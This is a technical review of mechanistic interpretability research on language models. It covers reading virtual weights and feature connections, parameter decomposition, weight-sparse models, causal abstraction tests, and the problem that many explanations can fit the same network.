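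Anthropic researchers call a connection of this kind an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) identifies several in a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The units in its analysis are the input tokens, the positions in the text, 4,096 transcoder features and the possible output tokens, with about 331 million virtual weights between them. Because the model has only one layer, many of these weights connect input tokens directly to output tokens, so a bad dictionary of features cannot explain the results for those weights.

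The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

To tell such weights from useful ones, Turner, Wu and Batson measure two things. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities, which they estimate as

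$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the list of amounts the weight adds to each token's logit, the variance uses the model's probabilities $p$, and the average runs over many texts. If the weight affects only one token, with $a$ the amount added to its logit and $p$ its probability, the variance is $a^2 p(1-p)$. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5 gives ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives about 0.0002, because the token remains very unlikely. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect when other paths have already made the token it promotes very unlikely.

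A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. If the loss falls, the weight is harmful. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weight from "IN" is to "T", and the second most effective is to "E".

A weight's raw size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, all of which help. Another responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script.

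Even useful weights can be hard to interpret one at a time. A feature for newlines in computer code gets its largest positive direct weights from positions in the text, but positional input arriving through attention almost cancels them, so these weights are misleading on their own. The direct weight from the newline token is small, while the weights from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. Apparently attention supplies evidence that the text is code, and the negative weights keep the feature off on the wrong kinds of whitespace.

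Filtering removes many virtual weights but still leaves millions. Turner, Wu and Batson could delete the least effective 70% with a loss increase of only 0.01, and the least effective 85% with an increase of 0.07. In a sample spread over the whole range of effectiveness, the most effective weights were all helpful, but in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average. They estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the model.

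They suspect that the table is long because of the units it uses. When the units are single tokens, every pair of tokens needs its own entry, but a table whose units were languages or parts of speech might need only a few. English grammar is similarly short because its rules cover nouns and verbs rather than individual words like "dog" and "bites". Nobody has yet found units that would make this model's table short.

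### What a feature's connections reveal

Weights have been more useful for the narrower question of what a single feature does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each SAE feature with the matrices on either side of it. If $e_i$ is the feature's encoder vector and $d_i$ its decoder vector, then, leaving out normalisation,

$$\ell^{in}_i = e_i W_E^\top, \qquad \ell^{out}_i = d_i W_U$$

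where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns the final vector into logits. The first list shows which tokens tend to activate the feature, and the second shows which tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its ten leading tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors and its scores concentrate on few tokens.

About a quarter of the features in the SAEs they studied for Gemma-2 passed this test on the output side. That figure depends partly on their thresholds, which they set at the median of one layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features promote a coherent set of tokens, but over half do in the last layer. The share that responds to a coherent set of input tokens starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the network. In Gemma-2, both shares are high in the first and last layers and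 lower in the middle. Unlike Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for reading and predicting tokens.

The weights predicted effects on the model's output. Liu and Deng removed semantic features one at a time and compared each with a non-semantic feature of matched size that was active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its leading token more. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

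They also scored every pair of features for how strongly the two would interact in the next layer's attention, using essentially the same products that Kamath and colleagues examined on single prompts. Some features have high scores with very few others. Removing one of these changed the attention at its token by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature did. The scores can identify features that steer attention, but they are less reliable for predicting when those features do so, because the calculation makes each feature compete with every other feature in the dictionary. On a real prompt, a limited number of tokens compete, each with many active features.

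A description based on weights should also state what activates a feature in general. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes WeightLens, a method that tries to do this for transcoder features. It looks for input tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature, either direct or through earlier features. It then runs the model on each of these tokens alone and keeps those that activate the feature. The result is a small rule, such as "this feature responds to forms of this word", which should hold whatever the surrounding text. In one late layer of Gemma-2-2B, some features link a word to the one that usually follows it, as in "apologize for".

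WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, few came from the middle layers, where features depend heavily on context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that the descriptions were about as good as or better than those from the usual method, which describes a feature using the texts that activate it most. The exception was that the features were more often active on unrelated text. When they steered single features, the effects on the output matched the descriptions poorly for every method they tested. They attribute this to redundancy, since other features can compensate for the one they steered.

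For features that depend on context, a second method, CircuitLens, goes back to using data. It groups the texts that activate a feature by which earlier features and attention heads contributed. Features in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B had 1.05 groups on average, and those in layer 7 had 4.5. The number depends on the clustering settings, but if several groups reflect different routes to the same feature, no single rule describes when that feature is active, and an explanation would have to list the alternatives.

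Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, study the later features that a given feature affects. They describe their May 2026 results as preliminary. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, two of its active features seem to represent green. The two features respond to similar texts and promote similar words, but suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other does not change the answer.

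The feature that matters connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other connects to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. Goel and colleagues therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. This time, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

They also assembled ten groups of three to five similar features in which only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, it scored 0.457. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes as well brought it to 0.355. The connections evidently contain information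 that the usual descriptions lack. However, ten groups is a small test, and the ranking was still often wrong.

Goel and colleagues adjusted the raw virtual weights for how often the features are active together. This removes many interference weights but makes the result depend on the texts used for the adjustment. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the adjusted weights often differ greatly from the raw ones. A rule found in the adjusted weights describes how the model usually behaves on familiar text, but a grammar may also have to cover unfamiliar sentences.

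### Splitting the weights into components

All of these methods depend on features that an SAE or transcoder has already extracted from activations. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead, so it addresses Sharkey and colleagues' objection that SAEs don't describe a network's mechanisms. It divides a network's weights into simple components that sum to the original weights, only a few of which are necessary on any one input.

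The first condition is too weak by itself. For example, the matrix that leaves two-dimensional vectors unchanged can be split into one component for each coordinate or one for each diagonal. Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the coordinate components are better, because each input needs only one of them but would need both diagonal components.

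The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, makes every component as large as the whole network, which is impractical for big models. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents of the form

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction $V_c$ is in the incoming vector and adds that much of $U_c$ to the result. Researchers can later group subcomponents from different matrices into full components. They also train a second network to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$ at each token, from 0 for unnecessary to 1 for necessary. They then multiply each subcomponent by

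$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary subcomponent always stays at full strength, while an unnecessary one can take any strength. Training penalises changes in the model's output under these random settings.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replace some of the random numbers with numbers that an optimiser selects to cause as much damage as possible. They call this method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. They also penalise how often each subcomponent is necessary, so that a single subcomponent is less likely to combine several unrelated mechanisms.

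Adversarial choices can have a much larger effect than random ones. Suppose 100 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents each change a logit by 0.1, half of them upward and half downward. Their total effect is zero whether all are present or all are absent. With random strengths, their effects nearly cancel, typically changing the logit by about 0.3. An adversary can keep the 50 that raise the logit and remove the 50 that lower it, for a change of 5. Only the adversarial choice shows how much these subcomponents can affect the computation.

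The same test rules out a lookup table with a separate component for every training text, where each component produces the right output for its own text and all the others count as unnecessary. Such a table would pass a test that removed all the unnecessary components together, but it would fail if some of them stayed on, because they would interfere with the answer. The stricter test should also make explanations of different inputs compatible, because the components that explain one sentence must keep working when those that explain another are present.

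Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the roughly 28 million outside the token embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but the method used only about 10,000, and an average of 205 were necessary per token. They tested how well the model predicts text with different sets of subcomponents. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

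| Subcomponents present | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with some causal importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A model with the small sets of subcomponents performs like one that stopped training early, even though the losses look close, because the last stretch of training brings only small gains. For comparison, the VPD paper cites an SAE with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, which gave the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. VPD's task is harder, since it replaces every layer at once, though in a much smaller model.

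The adversarial results are worse. The altered model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 after the adversary had optimised for 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. So some combinations of "unnecessary" subcomponents still strongly affect the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think the method can do better but doubt that perfect robustness is desirable, because an adversary can combine random interference from circuits that play almost no role on normal inputs. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

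VPD had a clear advantage over transcoders when given more capacity. Transcoder features split in larger dictionaries, as SAE features do, but the number of subcomponents VPD used did not grow when it had up to eight times as many available. VPD also needed fewer active pieces than transcoders for a given loss, but this advantage disappeared when both kinds of method had the same training objectives.

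### Rules for attention

The most rule-like findings from VPD concern attention. Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but most of the query and key subcomponents span several heads. For each head, the matrix that determines attention scores becomes a sum over pairs:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,(U_{Q,c}\cdot U_{K,c'})\,V_{K,c'}^\top$$

The number in brackets measures how strongly query subcomponent $c$ interacts with key subcomponent $c'$. It is the same for every text, apart from a correction for the distance between the two tokens. The model's second attention layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs, few enough for a person to look through. The features active on just two tokens can form 10,000 pairs.

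One pair of query and key subcomponents is active on almost every token and directs attention, across several heads, to the tokens just before it. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this interaction directs attention to the most recent boundary in the text.

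Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key subcomponent for "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", which tend to precede different kinds of text from "she is". One can state this rule without mentioning any particular sentence, and it holds even where grammar does not link the two words. For example, "is" may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. That counts in favour of the analysis, since the aim is to find the model's rules, including the crude ones.

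Bushnaq and colleagues also traced computations through all four layers. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents are enough to raise this to 0.895. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess", and two respond to "lost" and promote a pronoun. The six also work when "lady" replaces "princess", which suggests a short general rule. However, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005 when the other subcomponents are set adversarially. The six can produce the answer, but they don't include whatever normally suppresses competing answers.

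Adversarial pruning left 150 subcomponents, and the probability stayed at 0.443 or above even when an adversary could adjust the rest. Ninety-five of these were also in the corresponding set for "The prince lost his", at the same positions. The overlap suggests that the model reuses much of the computation, though nobody has explained what most of the 150 do. Bushnaq and colleagues believe many published circuits have the same defect as the set of six, because researchers often search for the smallest part of a network that gives the right answer without testing it against an adversary.

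### An edit without training

If a subcomponent implements a rule, changing it should change the model's behaviour wherever the rule applies and nowhere else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but barely responds to colons elsewhere. They replaced its output vector $U_c$ with a multiple of the direction for the letter "o". Without further training, the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

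They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more on the rest of the text. The hand edit is good evidence that this subcomponent has the same function across many contexts. But they chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to handle them exclusively, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

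### From subcomponents to mechanisms

A subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but most rules involve several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents that tend to be necessary at the same token, and stopped merging groups when doing so would no longer shorten the overall description. They did not tune this step carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses.

The method compares subcomponents only at the same token, so it has no reason to group subcomponents that work together across tokens. In the rule for "it is", the key subcomponent is necessary at "it" and the query subcomponent at "is", and neither does anything without the other. This gap matters particularly for composition because the relations a grammar describes mostly hold between different words, so the method would tend to miss those groups.

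VPD also leaves the nonlinear steps unexplained. Its attribution graphs, like those for transcoders, show how much one piece influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, and nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph alone. Preliminary work suggests that subcomponents interact in fairly simple ways inside the MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues also have no general measure of how simple a component is. Instead, they limit its form and penalize how often it is active, and these substitutes worked well enough.

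### Models with few connections

The remaining approach is to train the model to have simpler weights from the start. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weight-sparse transformers, whose training forces most weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron has only a handful of connections, so there are far fewer weights to read, and the missing connections are actually absent from the model. For each of several tasks, Gao and colleagues then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. In Turner, Wu and Batson's summary, sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable, and larger models improve the trade-off.

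Drori repeated the experiment and found that the circuits, though small and interpretable, could be unfaithful to the model's computation. The six subcomponents for "her" illustrate how this can happen, since a search for the smallest working circuit does not reward keeping the parts that suppress wrong answers.

Even a faithful circuit would show only how the sparse model does the task. An ordinary model trained on the same text might do it differently, though the sparse model could still suggest what to look for. Other researchers have applied sparsity to a transcoder for an ordinary model, by forcing each feature to depend on only a few earlier ones. This keeps the original model but brings back the risk that the transcoder computes the right outputs by a different method than the model uses.

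### Boolean rules in shared neurons

Combinatorial interpretability, which Adler, Alistarh and Shavit proposed in 2025, looks for rules in the pattern of positive and negative weights. It concerns networks that compute Boolean expressions, such as "A and B". On their account, the network assigns each expression a set of neurons, and the inputs to that expression have positive weights to those neurons. Different expressions can share neurons. Suppose a network must compute both "A and B" and "C and D", and its neurons are

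$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(A+B-1),\quad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(A+B+C+D-1),\quad n_3 = \text{ReLU}(C+D-1)$$

The output ReLU($n_1 + n_2 - 1$) is 1 if only A and B are present, and 0 for every other pair. The neuron $n_2$ looks polysemantic by itself, but the signs of the weights show which inputs belong together. If A, C and D are all present, the output is wrongly 1, because $n_2$ alone reaches 2. Sharing neurons therefore works only while few inputs are active. Reading the weights this way gives something very close to a written rule, but the complete analyses cover small networks trained on logical tasks, where researchers know in advance what kind of rule to expect.

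### How close these come to a grammar

The three approaches have reached different scales. Liu and Deng could check individual features in a model with 9 billion parameters, but the full table of connections exists only for a model with 2.9 million, and that table is larger than the model itself. VPD covers about 28 million of the 67 million weights in its model, leaving out the token embeddings. Weight-sparse training avoids the problem of taking apart an existing model, but it means studying a different model instead.

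VPD has the best case for faithfulness, largely because its own testing has revealed its failures. Its components are pieces of the actual weights, and it includes a demanding test of whether the parts it labels unnecessary really are, though it passes that test only against a weak adversary. Virtual weights are also products of a model's real weights, but any errors in the features they connect carry over to them and to any rules read from them.

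Each approach has produced some general rules. VPD's rules for attention are the best examples, because they relate two positions in a text and apply to words the researchers didn't choose in advance. Even these rules explain only part of the computation. The rule for "it is" describes when a verb will attend to an earlier word and roughly what information it will collect, but Bushnaq and colleagues have not worked out how the later layers use that information to choose the next word.

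## When explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole

A researcher could collect thousands of rules like the one for "it is" and still be unable to predict which word a model will choose next. In philosophy of language, a language is compositional if the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Philosophers usually credit this principle to the logician Gottlob Frege. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to explanations. Someone who understands each part of a network and knows how the parts connect should be able to derive what the network does, and to trace any piece of its behaviour back to the parts responsible.

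Correct descriptions of a network's parts explain the whole only if they are detailed enough to determine what the network does and simple enough for a person to combine. For example, a researcher could correctly describe every neuron in a network that adds three numbers as "a weighted sum followed by ReLU", but nobody could tell from these descriptions that the network adds. If the researcher also listed all the weights, a reader could compute the output, but only by running the network by hand.

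### Right answers and right steps

Suppose a model adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*. One explanation is that it computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. Another is that it computes *b* + *c* and then adds *a*. Both explanations give the right output for all 1,000 inputs, so both have what Gauderis and colleagues call behavioural faithfulness. They differ in explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's intermediate states. A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step has behavioural faithfulness but lacks explanatory faithfulness.

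An explanation can be more or less faithful to a network, and how faithful it is depends on the inputs. For example, it could match the network's internal states closely on small numbers but badly on large ones.

### Swapping an intermediate value

Causal abstraction is the most developed way to test whether the steps of a proposed algorithm match those of a network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out the general theory in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. In this framework, an algorithm is a good abstraction of a network if corresponding interventions on the two have the same effect.

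Suppose a researcher claims that a group of neurons in the adding network holds *a* + *b*. To test this, they run the network on a source input, say 4, 5 and 9, and record those neurons' activity. They then run it on a base input, say 1, 2 and 3, but replace the same neurons' activity with the recorded values. Without this change, the network outputs 6. If the claim is right, the neurons now hold 4 + 5 = 9, the rest of the network adds the base's 3, and the output is 12. Some other hypotheses about the neurons would lead to different outputs.

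| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| *a* alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| the total | 18 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 |

For some inputs, the swap can't distinguish the first two hypotheses. With 4, 5 and 6 as the source, both would predict 12 (9 + 3 and 1 + 11). *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) makes the general point that an abstraction is only as strong as the set of interventions on which it holds.

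Researchers therefore repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X} \mathbf{1}\{N_{s\to b} = A_{s\to b}\}$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $N_{s\to b}$ is the network's output on base $b$ after it receives the value from source $s$, and $A_{s\to b}$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The adding network has 1,000 inputs, which make a million source-base pairs. For larger networks, researchers test a random sample of pairs.

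Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about what the network has computed. The neurons might hold *a* and *b* separately, without having added them yet. Swapping them all would replace 1 and 2 with 4 and 5, and the output would again be 12. The theory allows this because a researcher can always translate the pair (4, 5) as 9. To find out whether the network has already added the numbers, the researcher would have to look for a part of the group that holds *a* by itself and see whether swapping only that part changes the output to 9.

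The researcher also has to find where the network represents each variable, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show this. A stricter definition, constructive causal abstraction, requires a separate block of the network for every variable in the algorithm. But a language model may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. The usual remedy is distributed alignment search, which learns a map that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates, then uses the inverse of the map to turn the result back into an activation. Training adjusts the map to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. In most studies the map is a rotation, which assumes that the model represents the variable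 linearly.

### Wiring and functions

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that a researcher already has in mind. Gauderis and colleagues want to compare possible explanations and search for better ones. They first separate a model's wiring, which they call its syntax, from the functions its parts compute, which they call its semantics. The syntax is a diagram of boxes connected by wires. In the adding network, one box might take *a* and *b*, and a second box might take the first one's output and *c*. The semantics supplies the function inside each box, which is addition for both boxes here.

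An interpretation then consists of two mappings into terms a person understands. One assigns an explanation to each piece of the diagram, and the other assigns one to each function based on what it computes. The two must agree. If a researcher labels the first box "adds *a* and *b*" but the function inside it returns the larger of the two numbers, the mappings disagree and the interpretation fails. This condition rules out labels that nobody has checked against a part's behaviour, as well as accounts that describe only the model's behaviour and would be the same for any other model with the same outputs.

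The mappings could still agree by being vague, for example by calling every box "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could rebuild each part from its explanation to within a chosen error:

$$d(f, \hat{f}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every part } f$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the rebuilt function and $d$ measures how far apart two functions are. They call this compositional faithfulness and argue that it also secures the behaviour of the whole. That is true if ε is zero. If ε is larger, errors can grow on the way through the network. An error of 0.01 in one part becomes an error of 1 if the next part multiplies by 100, and Gauderis and colleagues don't bound this growth.

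Many interpretations can meet these conditions, so they need a way to rank them. They use description length, the number of bits it takes to write something down:

$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The last term is the extra information needed to correct the explanation's mistakes. They limit this error and look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

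How long an explanation is for a person depends on what that person already knows, which makes it hard to measure. Gauderis and colleagues instead prove an upper bound:

$$L(\text{explanation}) \le L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_f L(f) + L(\text{translation})$$

A description of the wiring, each part's function and the procedure for translating functions into human terms is always enough to produce the explanation of the whole, so the shortest possible explanation can't be longer than that description.

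A computer can measure and reduce the first two terms. Compressive refinement redraws the wiring to reduce their total without changing what the model computes. Gauderis and colleagues illustrate it with a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire.

The classifier drawn as one box has 4 × 64 = 256 weights, one input wire and one output wire, and takes 2,096 bits. In a second drawing, half of the inputs go through a shared box, which feeds both an animal box and a colour box. This drawing has 208 weights and a combined total of ten boxes and wires, and takes 1,824 bits. The third drawing removes the wire from the shared box to the colour box, along with eight weights, and takes 1,744 bits. The animal and the colour are now on separate paths, so a person can explain one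 without mentioning the other.

The example also shows that seeking the shortest drawing could hide part of the computation. Because the classifier is linear, one could merge the shared box and the animal box into a single box with 2 × 32 = 64 weights. By the same counting rules, the total would fall to 1,136 bits. This drawing is by far the shortest of the four, but it omits an intermediate step that the original model takes. The strict definition of refinement rules out the merger because each original part must have a counterpart in the new drawing. The looser definition, which Gauderis and colleagues adopt for approximate work, would permit the merger because it compares only the outputs of the whole model. They place attribution graphs in this looser category and acknowledge that parts of the original need not correspond to anything in the result.

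The other main result is that a refinement lowers the upper bound, or leaves it unchanged, exactly when it saves at least as many bits on wiring and functions as it adds for translating the parts into human terms. This follows directly from the definition of the bound. Lowering the upper bound doesn't necessarily mean that the shortest explanation gets shorter, because that explanation may be well below the bound both before and after the refinement.

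Gauderis and colleagues show that every compressive refinement helps human understanding if the coding scheme gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. But nobody knows how to write such a code for a language model. They find some encouragement in a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has explanatory knowledge, though their proofs don't depend on it. They also cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function breaks down into a manageable number of functions of a few variables each. A compact diagram therefore exists for such a function, but a trained network might not be organised that way.

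The bit count for the classifier is the only worked example. Gauderis and colleagues have not applied the framework to a trained network, and they leave describing and validating the parts to others. They state clearly what a compositional explanation would have to achieve, but no evidence yet shows that language models have one.

### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation may pass every test. This problem came up earlier for individual features, with SAEs trained with different seeds. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) raises it for whole explanations, using the term identifiability from statistics. A method makes explanations identifiable if exactly one explanation meets the method's own standards.

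Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks, small enough to search exhaustively, on logical functions. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In this network they found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave the right answers on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates whose values were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

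They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm.

One reason for these numbers is that a small task leaves many differences between explanations untested. In another XOR network of the same size, one neuron can be read as "not both inputs are 1" and another as "neither input is 1". A neuron in the next layer is high whenever "not both" is true. It could be described as copying "not both" or as computing "not both, or neither". The two explanations would predict different outputs only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which is impossible for any input.

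Some of the disagreement is only about wording. Four of the 56 XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried on this network fitted it perfectly. Two of these, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which state of a neuron counts as true. Other differences are more substantial. The gate for "at least one" could go in either of two neurons, which gives two different accounts of where the computation happens.

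The problem grew worse as hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

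These counts may not apply to language models, which do much more than compute XOR. The circuit test is also lenient because it removes everything outside the circuit together, the kind of test that Bushnaq and colleagues found inadequate. An adversarial version might eliminate many of the 85 circuits. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. They found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

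### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the alignment map can cause a more extreme failure. The paper proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, meaning that every swap has the predicted effect. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. It also assumes that each layer has a spare neuron and that the network's order of computation is compatible with the algorithm's.

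The adding network shows why this works. Suppose it computes *a* + *b*, but a researcher wants to find *b* + *c* in it. All three inputs can be recovered from the activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute *b* + *c* and put it in one coordinate. The researcher then replaces that coordinate with 14 from the source, while the other coordinates still come from 1, 2 and 3. No ordinary input produces that combination, so the map can turn it into any unused activation, including one that makes the network output 15. The network then passes the test for *b* + *c*, even though the map computed that sum and produced the activation that gives 15.

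Trained maps can make an algorithm match a model that cannot do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible map, this algorithm perfectly matched Pythia language models with random weights. It also matched trained models that were too small to do the task.

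The result depends on the map being very flexible, and the maps can fail outside their training data. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training. A map that computes the answer itself apparently learns about particular names, whereas a map that captures a real variable for word order should work for any name. Testing on new words is therefore an easy safeguard. The proof guarantees only that some map exists, so it can't predict whether a learned map will pass this test.

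### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, which can't store a table of inputs and answers. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task. The IIA for linear maps rose with the model's performance, as it should if it measured something about the model.

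But a researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the model represents variables linearly, which is something interpretability is supposed to investigate. If the model represents a variable non-linearly, the test may miss it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find the pattern for linear maps intuitively persuasive but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. They leave researchers to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity case by case.

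Linear maps can also find variables that a model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how, using the absurd rule that a verb should be singular after "man" and plural after "woman". Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and no later part of the model uses it. The model makes the verb plural if the second is above 0 and singular otherwise. "Man" is (−1, −0.5) and "woman" is (1, −0.5), so both correctly get a singular verb.

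Swapping the component along the diagonal between the two coordinates, with "woman" as the source and "man" as the base, adds (1, 1) to the activation of "man", giving (0, 0.5). The verb becomes plural, so the source's gender has controlled the verb's number, although nothing in the model connects the two. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, but in theirs the activation along the direction that changes the output is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Here, the model uses the second coordinate all the time. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a false variable whenever one direction separates the inputs well enough and another controls the output.

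A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced the false gender rule in Pythia-1B. The same kind of map seemed to find a more plausible variable in Llama-3.1-8B, the "carry" in two-digit addition. For 27 + 64 the model answers 91, and swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. These swaps often worked. But removing the two dimensions that the map had identified lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently didn't need those dimensions for carrying, unless it could compensate for their loss.

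A second check is to see where ordinary activations lie. If the model uses a variable such as the subject's number, activations from inputs with plural subjects should already lie in the region that leads to plural verbs. For the false variables, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction changed the output. So a simple map makes false matches harder to produce, but tests like these are still needed.

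### Preferring the shortest explanation

Another response is to penalize complexity, as Gauderis and colleagues do. Their upper bound includes the length of the translation from the model's parts into human terms. An interpretation that depended on a table of every combination of inputs would be very long, while one that used a single direction would be short. This is a sensible answer to the random networks, because there the map has to contain the algorithm.

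Choosing the shortest explanation helps less when all the candidates are simple. "Add *a* and *b* first" is as long as "add *b* and *c* first", and only an intervention can decide between them. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments either, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Which explanation is shortest can also depend on how many bits each wire or weight is assigned. In the classifier example, a drawing with more wires but fewer weights would look worse if each wire counted as 100 bits instead of 16.

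### Accepting a family of explanations

Perhaps researchers don't need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. Someone who wants only to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets them do so.

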